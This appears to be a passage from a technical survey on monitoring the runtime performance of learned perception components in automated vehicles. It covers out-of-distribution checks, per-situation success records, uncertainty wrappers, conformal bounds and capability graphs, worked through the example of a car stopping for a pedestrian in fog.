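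The situation also determines what the car must be able to do. *A Knowledge-based Approach for the Automatic Construction of Skill Graphs* (Jatzkowski, Menzel and colleagues, 2021) links elements of a scene to the driving skills they require. It describes the scene in five layers: the road, traffic infrastructure, temporary changes to either, objects and environmental conditions. For simplicity, its database leaves out temporary changes such as roadworks. A stored map is likely to miss these too, so a car needs another source of information about them.

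### Comparing images with the training data

An input is *out of distribution* if it comes from a different statistical distribution than the training data. Fog causes what Hodge and colleagues call a covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between an input and its correct label stays the same. For example, a person looks different in fog but should still be labelled a person. In a semantic shift, the content of the scene changes, for instance when a new type of vehicle appears.

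The image monitor of Torens and colleagues reduces each image to four numbers between 0 and 1: brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are and drops when contrast is low. The monitor can check each number separately. Engineers fit a curve to the number's distribution over the training images and cut off the most extreme values, such as the outer 1%. If each check rejects 1% of ordinary images and the four checks are independent, together they reject about 4%. At 15 images per second, this means a false alarm every 1.7 seconds on average, so a single unusual image should not trigger a response.

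Separate checks miss unusual combinations. For these, Torens and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the numbers vary together:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of numbers for the current image, μ is the average of such lists over the training images, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how strongly each pair of numbers is correlated.

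Suppose that brighter training images usually contain more edges, with a correlation of 0.8. An image that is one standard deviation above average in both has a distance of about 1.1. A scene in daytime fog might instead be one standard deviation above average in brightness but one below in edges. Neither value is unusual on its own, but the distance is about 3.2. If both values follow a normal distribution, a cut-off of 3 rejects this image and only about 1% of the training images. A lower cut-off would catch more unusual images but leave the car without a usable detector more often.

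SafeML, a family of statistical methods, compares a whole batch of recent inputs with the training data. *Keep your Distance* (2022) sets out the procedure:

1. During training, engineers store the distribution of each feature for each class, such as "pedestrian". They use the empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF), which gives the share of samples at or below each value.
2. In operation, the monitor collects inputs until it has enough, sorts them by the class that the network assigned to them, and computes the same curves.
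3. It measures the distance between each new curve and the stored one.
4. A bootstrap test, which resamples the data many times, estimates how easily chance alone could produce such a distance.
5. If the distance is below a threshold, the system can trust the network's decisions.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves. If 30% of the training images but 75% of the recent ones have an edge value of 0.2 or less, and the gap is largest at that value, the distance is 0.45.

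The user has to choose the threshold. One sensible way is to measure the distance on fresh data from familiar conditions and on recordings in which the network's accuracy was unacceptable, then set the threshold between the two sets of distances. This works only if the sets hardly overlap. *StaDRe and StaDRo* (2022) reports that earlier SafeML experiments found a correlation between statistical distance and classifier performance, but *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes tuning the threshold as a challenge.

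SafeML has two further weaknesses for the car in the example. At ten images per second, a batch of 100 takes ten seconds to collect, and at 50 km/h the car travels 139 m in that time. SafeML is therefore better suited to gradual changes, such as a lens that slowly gets dirty, than to a sudden bank of fog. The monitor also sorts inputs by the network's decisions, so a pedestrian the network misses never enters the pedestrian sample.

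### Unusual images and wrong detections

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests an ODD monitor and an out-of-distribution monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD set ranges for the aircraft's position and attitude, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10°. It also required clear daylight without fog, but the monitor could not check this because the dataset contained no weather data. The out-of-distribution monitor used separate limits on the four image properties from the drone study.

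The test set consisted of 2,212 synthetic images of runways that were not in the training set. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, reported a false one or placed its box too inaccurately. By this strict measure, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The ODD monitor rejected 20.5% of the images and caught 23% of the errors, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 20.5%.

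Dario and colleagues then added artificial fog, blur and noise. The table shows the out-of-distribution monitor's results, and the last two columns are calculated from their published figures.

| Images | Network wrong | Images rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Light fog | 24% | 40% | 37% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 79% | 76% |
| Dense fog | 29% | 95% | 96% |
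| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 16% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% |

In every row, the share of errors the monitor caught was about the same as the share of all images it rejected. The monitor recognised dense fog well, but within any one condition it was hardly better than chance at picking out the images the network got wrong. The network was still right on 71% of the dense fog images, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those too. Frosted blur caused more errors than dense fog, but the monitor rejected blurred images no more often than ordinary ones.

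A network can generalise, so it may process an unfamiliar image correctly. In fog, for example, the outline of a runway may remain clear enough to recognise even if the brightness of the whole image is unusual. The network can also make errors on familiar images, because it may not have learned everything in its training data. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a rare traffic sign that appears in only a few training images. A car's detector might also miss a pedestrian half hidden by a van on a clear day. The pedestrian occupies too little of the image to make its overall brightness or edges unusual.

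These results come from synthetic images, one small network and a deliberately simple monitor, and more complex methods may do better. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use. An ODD monitor is worth having even if it predicts errors poorly, because the engineers' test evidence no longer applies outside the ODD, even when the network is right. An alarm from either monitor is a reason to rely less on the detector. When neither raises an alarm, the car still needs separate evidence that the detector is working.

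### When the monitor uses the same camera

Fog can disable the detector and its monitor together if both depend on the same camera. For example, a car might estimate visibility from the farthest lane marking its camera can see. If it finds no marking, it cannot tell from that alone whether the fog is dense or the road has no markings. If the software then keeps the last good value, such as 200 m, the car enters dense fog with that value as its recorded visibility. It may also be impossible to tell from the camera image whether fog or a dirty lens is blocking the view, and a dirty lens will stay dirty after the car leaves the fog.

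A separate fog sensor or a message from roadside equipment would help, but it cannot replace image checks. In the runway experiment, fog and blur changed the images but not the position data, so the ODD monitor could not have detected them. Similarly, a fog sensor cannot detect dirt on the camera lens. The car needs both an independent source for the weather and an image check for the camera. When they disagree, it should act on whichever indicates worse conditions.

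Two sensors are not necessarily independent. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that redundant components may share software, communication, calibration or power. They may also share a physical weakness. For example, a second camera beside the first protects against a broken cable but not against fog.

### Reporting the context in time

A fog sensor on the car measures the air around the car. By the time it reports fog, the detector has already lost range and the car is going too fast, so the report is accurate but too late to prevent a negative margin.

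A context estimate must therefore stay valid for as long as a recovery would take. Let V be the time after measurement for which the estimate holds, A its age when the car uses it, and T the time the car needs to decide on a response and complete it. The rule is then

A + T ≤ V

Suppose an estimate of visibility is valid for ten seconds and is already two seconds old. If the system responds by slowing down, which takes five seconds, it will finish while the estimate is still valid. But if it hands control to a driver who needs ten seconds to take over, the estimate will expire two seconds before the driver is ready. Schneider and colleagues report that people often question this kind of handover because drivers need more time than today's perception systems can look ahead.

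Engineers can increase V by giving the car information about the road ahead, such as weather forecasts, roadside sensors or reports from other cars. The monitor can also look for a trend. If visibility has fallen from 200 m to 150 m in five seconds, at the same rate it will reach the 50 m limit in another ten. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes a way to learn monitors that predict, from a sequence of observations, whether a system is about to leave its ODD. The drone's zone monitor more simply reported that the aircraft was close to an edge.

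A prediction can fail if conditions change abruptly, as at the edge of a fog bank. V therefore has to reflect how fast conditions can change, which may be much faster than usual. If the estimate still doesn't hold for long enough, the car can choose a quicker response or drive as though the worse conditions had already begun. In patchy fog, a car that cannot detect the next patch in time should already be going slowly on the clear stretch before it.

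## Estimating how well a learned component is performing now

A fog sensor can report that visibility has dropped to 60 m, but the car also needs an estimate of how far away its detector can find a pedestrian in that fog. It cannot measure this directly, because the detector gives the same output when it misses a person as when the road is empty. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, write that "a miss leaves no trace at run time". The detector gives confidence scores only to objects it finds, and its recall, the share of objects it finds, can fall in bad weather while those scores stay the same.

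The car therefore has to infer the detector's performance from cases where the right answer is known. Most of these come from recordings that people have labelled, but a few can come from the car's own driving. If the car first detects a pedestrian at 12 m, its software can look back at earlier images and establish that she was already visible at 30 m. This comes too late to help with that pedestrian, but it adds evidence for later estimates of the detector's performance.

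Engineers can turn such evidence into an estimate of current performance by keeping success records for each situation, building an uncertainty wrapper, or calculating a conformal bound. If they have a proof that the system is safe under certain assumptions, they can also monitor whether those assumptions still hold.

### Success records for each situation

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) present a framework from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) that keeps a separate record of a car's hits and misses for each situation. A single recall figure calculated over all recordings would be right on average but could be badly wrong in fog.

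The framework gives each learned component a contract with assumptions and a guarantee. The assumptions are beliefs about the context, which engineers describe using a few features, such as rain (yes or no), wind (high or low) and time (day or night). Each combination of feature values is one situation, so these three features give eight situations. For each situation, the guarantee contains a claim, for example that the detector does not miss a person, and a measure of how well the evidence supports that claim.

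This measure is an *opinion* in subjective logic, a form of probability calculus that distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence of failure. An opinion consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. After r successes and s failures, they are

b = r/(r + s + W)

d = s/(r + s + W)

u = W/(r + s + W)

W is the prior weight, normally 2 for a yes-or-no question. The expected probability of success is

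E = b + a·u

where a is the base rate, the probability assumed before there is any evidence, normally 0.5. With no evidence, u is 1 and E is 0.5. As the counts grow, u shrinks towards zero. The formulas assume that every attempt within a situation is an independent trial with the same chance of success.

Herd and colleagues applied this to YOLOv12, an object-detection network they trained on BDD100K, a set of 100,000 labelled driving images. They tested it on the 10,000 images in the validation set and counted each labelled person as a success if the network found them and as a failure if it didn't.

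| Situation | Found | Missed | Uncertainty | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.0053 | 0.581 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.0833 | 0.250 |

In the last row, the 5 hits, 17 misses and prior weight of 2 add up to a denominator of 24. This gives b = 5/24 = 0.208, d = 17/24 = 0.708 and u = 2/24 = 0.083, so E = 0.208 + 0.5 × 0.083 = 0.250. The pooled figure is almost the same as the one for clear days, so it doesn't show that the network found fewer than one in four people in the fog.

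According to Herd and colleagues, low recall with low uncertainty indicates a systematic weakness in the network, while adequate recall with high uncertainty indicates a need for more tests. They put the foggy case in the second category, which contradicts their own figure of 0.250. The uncertainty is also too low to leave open whether recall is adequate, since the opinion for the foggy case corresponds to a probability distribution over the true recall, 95% of which lies between about 0.10 and 0.44. Twenty-two people are not much evidence, especially if several were in the same image, but until engineers have collected more, the car should treat this detector as very weak in fog.

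The framework can also combine all the situations into one overall opinion, weighting each by how often it occurs. For persons, the result has the same expected recall as the pooled count but about 21 times the uncertainty, because it accounts for doubt about rare situations and how often they occur. The expected recall depends on the mix of conditions in the dataset. A car that encountered half its pedestrians in clear daylight and half in fog at dawn would have an expected recall of about 0.45. The overall opinion is useful for a safety case, but a car choosing its speed needs the figure for its current situation.

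### When the situation is uncertain or mislabelled

When the car's situation is uncertain, CUBICS divides each new observation among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the probability of clear weather is 0.8 and that of fog is 0.2. If the detector misses a person, CUBICS adds 0.8 to the failure count for clear weather and 0.2 to the count for fog.

The experiments hardly tested this fractional update, because the situation was always known in the simulation and came from the dataset's labels in the BDD100K test. In the simulation, which had eight situations and ran for 5,000 cycles, the estimates converged on the true failure rates and remained more uncertain for rare situations, as they should.

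Herd and colleagues tested wrong labels by moving up to half of the clear-day evidence into the record of a harsher situation. The estimate for snowy nights, which had plenty of its own data, changed moderately, while the one for foggy dawns changed visibly even when little evidence was moved. They conclude that wrong labels mainly blur the differences between situations and do not make the estimates overconfident. However, under their formulas, moving only 1% of the clear-day record (27 hits and 15 misses) into the foggy record doubles the expected recall in fog from 0.25 to 0.50 and reduces the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030. The car would then rely more on its detector in fog because of images taken on clear days.

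Fractional updates can cause the same error gradually, because most driving takes place in good weather and some of the successes there will be counted toward fog. A more cautious rule would count a miss in full for every situation in which it might have occurred, and count a success only when the situation is certain.

The base rate matters when there is little evidence. When Herd and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.9, the expected recall rose only from 0.6499 to 0.6503 on clear days, but from 0.217 to 0.283 in the foggy case. When the only evidence is a single truck on a foggy night, which the network missed, a plain count gives a recall of zero and CUBICS gives 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67. All of that 0.33 comes from the base rate. For a safety decision, it would make sense to set the base rate to zero so that missing evidence never raises the estimated recall.

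Herd and colleagues evaluated one component on stored data, not in a moving car, and left combining several components' contracts for later work. They also acknowledge that old evidence counts as much as new in their records, so a gradual decline in performance may go unnoticed for a long time. Every miss also counts equally, although missing a nearby, fully visible pedestrian is worse than missing a distant, half-hidden one. Misses may also cluster within a situation, for instance among people in dark clothing at night. Engineers could divide the situations more finely, but ten features with three values each already give 59,049 situations, most of which would have hardly any data.

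### How much evidence a low miss rate needs

Suppose engineers want to show that the detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians in a given situation. If the true miss rate were 1%, the probability of no misses in n independent trials would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. So 299 independent trials without a miss support a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence. If there is one miss, they need 473 trials in total. A miss rate below 0.1% requires 2,995 trials without a miss. Even if YOLOv12 had found all 22 people in the fog, this would have supported only a miss rate below about 13%.

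These numbers apply to each situation separately, so 59,049 situations would need almost 18 million successes. If there is too little evidence for a situation, the detector's performance there should be reported as unknown. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that perception components explicitly report an "unknown" or degraded status, so that later components do not treat an uncertain result as fact.

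The requirement that the successes be independent rules out most of the images in a video. At ten images per second, a 30-second recording of a pedestrian contains 300 images, but they all show the same person in the same clothes and the same fog. If her coat blends into the background in one image, it probably does in the next one too. The recording is therefore closer to one trial than to 300. A standard correction is that n images are worth about

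n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where m is the number of images from each recording and ρ the correlation between outcomes within a recording. With 300 images from 30 recordings and a correlation of 0.5, this gives about 55.

Whether a study counts frames or whole recordings as independent can change its result. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, examined a detector that finds cars with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The detector rejected detections whose uncertainty was above a threshold, to keep the share of false detections within a limit. When Patel and Jung counted every frame as independent, they could show that some thresholds chosen at close range or in clear weather let the share of false detections exceed the limit at long range or in rain. When they counted whole recordings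 instead, neither of their datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, had enough recordings to show that any limit was met, or that any threshold had failed in a new condition.

A recall of 0.65 per person and image does not determine the probability of detecting a pedestrian in time. Suppose the car takes ten images of a pedestrian before it has to brake. If misses were independent from image to image, the detector would miss her in all ten only once in about 36,000 approaches. But the recall would also be 0.65 if the detector missed one pedestrian in ten in every image, perhaps because of dark clothing, and found the others in 72% of images. In that case, one pedestrian in ten would go undetected throughout the approach.

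For the car, a more useful trial is therefore one complete approach to a pedestrian, which succeeds only if the detector confirms her at or beyond the required distance. That distance was 52.1 m on the wet road in the earlier example, so a first detection at 40 m would be a failure, even if the detector found her in every later image.

### Uncertainty wrappers

Engineers can train a decision tree to find the conditions under which a component tends to fail, instead of choosing the situations by hand. Fraunhofer IESE, which also developed the risk-management loop, uses this idea in its *uncertainty wrapper*. The wrapper treats the component as a black box and estimates its probability of error. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, applied it to a network that recognises traffic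 signs. In general, engineers build and use a wrapper as follows.

1. They define the failure, because an uncertainty of 3% means nothing until it is clear what might go wrong. Here the failure was naming the wrong sign.
2. They list factors that make the input harder to interpret, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens, and train a decision tree on these factors and the network's errors. Each leaf of the tree groups images with similar error rates.
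3. They run fresh data through the tree and calculate an upper bound on the error rate in each leaf. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 samples per leaf and a confidence of 99.9%.
4. In operation, the wrapper finds the leaf that matches the current input and looks up its bound. It also estimates the probability that the network is outside its intended scope, for example because a car with a network for German signs has crossed the border.

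If a leaf contains n samples and k errors, one standard bound is the error rate q at which the probability of k or fewer errors is only 0.1%. With no errors this is

q = 1 − 0.001^(1/n)

which gives 3.4% for 200 samples. If p is the probability of being out of scope, and engineers cautiously count every out-of-scope result as wrong, the total uncertainty is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). With p at 2%, it comes to 5.3%.

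The bound is valid only if the calibration data represent the conditions of use. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) adds that the calibration data must be separate from the data used to build the tree. Otherwise a leaf may look reliable only because the tree grouped images on which the network happened to do well. The bound also depends on which factors the wrapper includes. If dark clothing is left out, people wearing it are spread over all the leaves, and each leaf's bound is an average that is too low for them. If the context is estimated wrongly, the wrapper uses the bound from the wrong leaf.

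Groß and colleagues used 1,307 series of photographs taken as a car approached a sign, and artificially added rain, haze, dirt and other defects. The network misread 7.89% of single images. Taking a majority vote over all the images so far reduced the error rate to 3.69% by the tenth image. If the errors were independent, the vote at the tenth image would be wrong in fewer than 0.1% of series, because the network would have to misread at least five of the ten images. Groß and colleagues attribute the dependence between errors to conditions that change slowly or not at all during an approach. When they multiplied the uncertainties of successive images, as if the errors were independent, the result was highly overconfident.

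They therefore built a second tree that also uses facts about the series, such as the share of images that agree with the current answer. With it, the wrapper could guarantee an error rate of at most 0.72% in about two thirds of cases, and its estimates were not overconfident on the test images. The stated confidence of 99.9% may still be too high because many of the calibration images were not independent. They came from only 392 series, each of which the team reused with 28 different settings.

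When a pedestrian detector misses someone, it produces no output to which the wrapper can attach an uncertainty, as it can to a wrong traffic sign classification. Engineers would have to apply the wrapper to a statement about the whole scene, such as "there is no pedestrian within 30 m", and count every missed person within that distance as an error.

### Conformal bounds

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) names conformal prediction as another way to obtain statistical guarantees from outside the model. This method doesn't require a decision tree or any assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. Kapoor and colleagues used it to set their threshold from 19 recorded runs.

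Conformal prediction can give the car's capability directly in metres. Engineers record n approaches to pedestrians in fog and note the distance at which the detector first confirms each one, or zero if it never does. They choose a tolerated failure rate α, calculate α(n + 1), round it down to a whole number k, and take the k-th smallest distance D. Then

P(next detection distance ≥ D) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 approaches and a failure rate of 5%, k is 5. If the fifth smallest distance is 18 m, the detector has at least a 95% probability of finding the next pedestrian at 18 m or more. A failure rate of 1% requires at least 99 approaches, and a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999. With 99 approaches, the 1% bound is the smallest distance.

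This guarantee is weaker than the one from the 299 successes calculated above, although it needs only 99 approaches. The 99% is an average over all the sets of 99 approaches that engineers might have recorded. For the set they did record, there can be a 37% chance that the true failure rate at the smallest distance is above 1%. To reduce that chance to 5%, they again need 299 approaches.

Taylor and colleagues used a related method, conformal risk control, to set the confidence score above which a detector reports an object. A lower threshold finds more objects but causes more false alarms. They chose the highest threshold τ for which

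n/(n + 1) · R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of calibration images, R(τ) is the average share of objects missed per image at that threshold, and α is the permitted share. The second term allows for the detector missing everything in the next image. For example, with 99 images and a permitted share of 20%, the average on the calibration images can be at most 19.2%.

Taylor and colleagues tested this on real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, the detector missed about 19% of objects in each, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. With a single threshold for all weather, it missed 25% in fog. On the BDD100K dataset, a threshold calibrated on clear days gave a miss rate of 28% to 36% at night. Separate night thresholds reduced this to below 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A car that braked for each one would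 be undrivable, and even a 20% miss rate is far from a safety target. The method also depends on identifying the weather, and they report that their attempts to do this from camera images did not reliably detect fog.

Both methods assume, as Kapoor and colleagues did, that the next case is exchangeable with the recorded ones. This assumption fails in several ways on the road.

- Weather persists. After a minute of fog the next image will almost certainly show fog too, so it is not a random draw from a mixed set of recordings.
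- Equipment ages. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear and sensor drift among the reasons why conformal guarantees do not strictly hold for robots in use.
- The system's own response can change the data. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a guarantee may become invalid when new safety margins alter how the system moves. A car that slows down in fog approaches pedestrians differently from the cars in the recordings. The change may well help the detector, but the guarantee no longer covers it.

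Calibrating separately for each kind of weather only partly solves the first problem, because fog varies. Standard quality measures also may not reveal that a threshold has stopped working. In rain, Patel and Jung's detector exceeded its limit on false detections when they treated frames as independent, but its uncertainty scores separated correct from wrong detections just as well as before.

### Confidence in the assumptions behind a proof

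Engineers can sometimes prove that a system such as a car or robot is safe if certain assumptions hold. In operation, the system then has to estimate whether those assumptions currently hold. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this, called CoCo.

One example is a simulated underwater vehicle, steered by a neural network, that inspects a pipeline and has to stay between 10 and 50 m from it. The proof that it does so covers certain combinations of distance and heading, and assumes that the vehicle moves as a mathematical model predicts. One monitor keeps many weighted guesses of the vehicle's position and heading, and its confidence is the share of the weight in the region the proof covers. Another checks whether the last four observations are consistent with the model. In about a third of the runs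 a fin got stuck, which limited the vehicle's turns and violated the assumption about its movement.

A monitor's raw confidence may not match reality. Its assumption might hold in only 70% of the cases in which it reports 0.9. Ruchkin and colleagues correct this with Platt scaling, which replaces a raw confidence m by

m′ = 1/(1 + exp(c·L + d)), where L = ln(m/(1 − m))

The constants c and d are fitted to runs in which it is known whether the assumption held, and the fitting can penalise overconfidence more heavily than excessive caution. If c is −1 and d is 0, the confidence does not change.

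If safety requires both assumptions, the simplest way to combine the monitors' confidences is to multiply them, so 0.95 and 0.90 give 0.855. Multiplying can magnify the monitors' errors. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that if the calibrated confidences are off by at most e₁ and e₂, and the combined confidence x is larger than both errors, the true probability is at least (x − e₁)(x − e₂). If x is 0.9 and both errors are 0.05, this lower bound is only about 0.72.

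The proof also assumes that the two assumptions are independent once the combined confidence is known. Ruchkin and colleagues consider this cautious unless violations share a cause, but the effect of a shared cause depends on how the assumptions combine. Suppose two sensors each work with a probability of 0.9 and fail only in fog, which disables both. If the system needs both sensors, multiplying their probabilities gives 0.81, while the true value is 0.90, so the estimate is cautious. If either sensor is enough, assuming independence gives 0.99, but the true value is still 0.90, so the chance of failure is ten times the estimate.

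Violations of the assumptions must also be associated with danger, as they were in the experiments. When an assumption was false, the underwater vehicle stayed safe in only 6% of cases, and a small simulated car that had to climb a hill within a time limit stayed safe in 18%. If a proof covers only a narrow range of conditions, the system will often be safe outside that range, and the monitor will raise many needless alarms.

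Ruchkin and colleagues measured how often a monitor gives a safe case a higher confidence than an unsafe one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the underwater vehicle, the product of the separate monitors' confidences scored 0.82, against 0.80 and 0.66 for the monitors alone. For the hill-climbing car, it scored 0.78, against 0.70 and 0.67. But in the confidence range where it was least accurate, the product overstated the probability of safety by about 18 percentage points in both examples. More cautious calibration corrected this for the underwater vehicle but made almost no difference for the car. They suggest using such a monitor for early warning rather than for the final decision on safety.

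In the running example, a proof that the car stops in time on a wet road might assume braking of at least 3.5 m/s² and a detection distance of at least 52.1 m. The car can monitor the braking assumption through wheel slip and temperature. It has no such measurement for the detection distance, so it still has to estimate that with a success record, an uncertainty wrapper or a conformal bound, and the combined confidence can be no more trustworthy than that estimate.

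## Working out what the whole system can do

Whether the car can stop for a pedestrian detected 45 m away depends on how quickly the software confirms the detection, how accurately the car measures its speed and how hard it can brake. The car therefore has to combine its estimates for individual components into an estimate for a whole manoeuvre, for example that it can stop for a pedestrian from up to 50 km/h. Engineers can enable this using a graph of capabilities, conditional safety certificates or contracts between components.

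### Skill and ability graphs

Researchers at the Technical University of Braunschweig break a manoeuvre down into the activities it depends on. *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes skills from abilities. A *skill* is an activity a system must carry out to reach its goals, such as detecting pedestrians. An *ability* is how well the system can carry out that activity, given its internal state and the current situation. An earlier paper from the group swapped the two terms because of a translation error, and *How to Drive* (2024) notes that researchers still do not always use them consistently. The group's later papers use "capability" for both.

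In a skill graph, each node is a skill and each arrow means "depends on". The graph has no loops, so no skill depends on itself. Jatzkowski and colleagues sort skills into seven categories. System skills and behavioural skills, such as keeping in lane, are near the top and depend on planning, perception and action skills. Data acquisition, such as reading a camera, and actuation, such as controlling the brakes, are at the bottom. Some dependencies are alternatives. For example, a car can perceive the course of its lane from a digital map or from images.

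Engineers draw the skill graph during design and attach requirements to the skills. In operation it becomes an ability graph, in which every node also has a performance level that the car calculates from measurements and from the nodes below. Nolte and colleagues give the example of an uncrewed vehicle that drives along the hard shoulder of a motorway at up to 10 km/h to protect road workers. It must stay at least 0.28 m from the lane marking on its left, so they require the skill of controlling lateral motion to overshoot by at most 0.28 m.

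The two limits are compatible only if the planned path is at least 0.56 m from the marking. If the vehicle also misjudges the marking's position by 0.10 m, the path must be at least 0.66 m away. Each node can meet its own limit while the combined errors violate the top-level limit, so the rule for combining performance levels matters as much as the levels.

### A graph for "stop for a pedestrian"

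A small graph for the running example could look like this, with illustrative values for the car in good condition on a dry road.

| Skill | Category | Depends on | Performance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for a pedestrian | Behavioural | Plan the stop, decelerate | Highest speed from which the car can stop in time |
| Plan the stop | Planning | Detect pedestrians, estimate own speed | Brakes take hold after 1 s |
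| Detect pedestrians | Perception | Acquire camera images | Reliable within 45 m |
| Estimate own speed | Perception | Read wheel sensors | Error too small to matter |
| Decelerate | Action | Control the brakes | 6 m/s² |
| Acquire camera images | Data acquisition | – | Sharpness of the image |
| Read wheel sensors | Data acquisition | – | Agreement between the wheels |
| Control the brakes | Actuation | – | Brake pressure |

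The level of the top node is the speed at which the required distance, calculated as before, equals the detection distance D:

v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2a(D − b))

With a delay of 1 s, braking at 6 m/s², a buffer of 5 m and a detection distance of 45 m, the maximum speed is 16.7 m/s, or 60 km/h.

Now dirt settles on the lens. The image check measures less sharpness, and test records for similarly dirty lenses give a detector range of 30 m. The shorter range passes up the graph through "detect pedestrians" and "plan the stop". Braking and speed measurement work as well as before, but the highest speed from which the car can stop in time drops to 12.3 m/s, or 44 km/h.

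A fault that affects one manoeuvre may leave another unaffected, so each manoeuvre needs its own graph. As Nolte and colleagues pointed out in 2020, a car that cannot detect what is behind it should not change lanes, but it can still drive straight across a junction if it can detect everything ahead and to the sides.

A graph is useful only if it contains every dependency that matters. Jatzkowski and colleagues report that experts forget important skills and dependencies when they draw graphs by hand, and that it is hard to keep overlapping graphs consistent. Their software starts from a basic graph drawn by experts for each behaviour and adds the skills required for the operational design domain (ODD). The resulting graph is correct only if the software's stored knowledge is correct and complete. According to *How to Drive*, no ability graph yet covered all the abilities a vehicle needs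 on public roads in 2024.

### A prototype with values set by experts

Schubert, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems*, turned such a graph into working software for a research vehicle with an electric motor at each wheel. They extended the graph down to hardware and software, so a drop in a motor's supply voltage could lower the rating of the "accelerate" capability.

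Measuring how every part affects every capability would have taken a long time, so the team asked experts. To keep the experts' task manageable, the team gave each node only four states: good, probably good, probably bad and bad. The experts wrote a rule for every combination of input states. Under one rule, for example, control of the vehicle's motion is bad if motion estimation is good, deceleration is probably good and acceleration is bad. A node with three inputs needs 64 rules, and a node with five needs 1,024.

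Software then converted the rules into a Bayesian network, which assigns a probability to each state of each node. It used fuzzy logic to spread some of the probability to neighbouring states, because the experts' judgements are imprecise. In operation, measurements set the bottom nodes, and an error signal sets a node straight to "bad". Finally, the monitor condenses the four probabilities into one score:

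score = 0.5 + (P₁ + 0.33·P₂ − 0.33·P₃ − P₄)/2

Here P₁ to P₄ are the probabilities of the four states, from good to bad. A node scores 66.5% when the "probably good" state has probability 1, and 33.5% when the "probably bad" state does.

The team tested the monitor on data recorded in the real vehicle and altered to simulate faults. In the scenario, the vehicle drove at 50 km/h on a straight one-way street and could keep its speed or stop. After two seconds, one or two motors failed. Later the vehicle's estimate of its position became uncertain, as can happen when buildings block satellite signals.

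| Simulated fault | Score for "accelerate" | Score for controlling motion while keeping speed |
|---|---|---|
| One motor fails | 63% | 54% |
| Two motors fail | 37% | Below 34% |
| One motor fails, then position becomes uncertain | 63% | 34% at lowest |
| Two motors fail, then position becomes uncertain | 37% | 27% at lowest |

The scores for stopping were much higher, because stopping does not require acceleration and the score for "decelerate" never fell below 90%. Schubert and colleagues suggest ruling out any manoeuvre that scores below 50%, which would leave only stopping after both kinds of fault.

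The experts rated the keeping-speed manoeuvre by the worst state among the capabilities it needs. The manoeuvre's score can still be lower than that of any single capability. For example, if two capabilities are independent and each is equally likely to be "probably good" or "probably bad", the probability that both are "probably good" is 25%. The manoeuvre then scores about 42%, although each capability scores 50%.

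The test shows that the software can process vehicle data and apply the experts' rules, but not that the rules are right, because the team did not compare the scores with how well the vehicle could actually drive after such faults. They also assumed the hydraulic brakes were flawless, and the rules apply only to this one scenario. Schubert and colleagues say it would be unwise to release a vehicle whose monitoring relies on expert intuition, and they want to replace the rules with measured relationships. This would also give the scores a physical meaning. A score of 54% has no unit, so the car cannot compare it with a requirement in metres or km/h.

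Work on the measurements has begun with single nodes. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026), from one of the projects that supported the prototype, focuses on predicting how well a vehicle can control its motion.

### Conditional safety certificates

The manufacturer of a single vehicle can draw its graph in advance. This is harder when machines from different manufacturers work together, because the combination may be one that nobody has analysed. The Fraunhofer group developed conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, for this case. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015) describes them as a first step towards *digital dependability identities*. Such an identity is a machine-readable model of a component's safety requirements, together with the arguments and evidence that the component meets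 them. The manufacturer issues it with the component and maintains it throughout the component's life.

A ConSert has four elements:

- A *guarantee* is a safety property that the system provides. There are usually several, ranked from best to worst.
- A *demand* is a safety property that the system needs from another system and that its manufacturer cannot check in advance.
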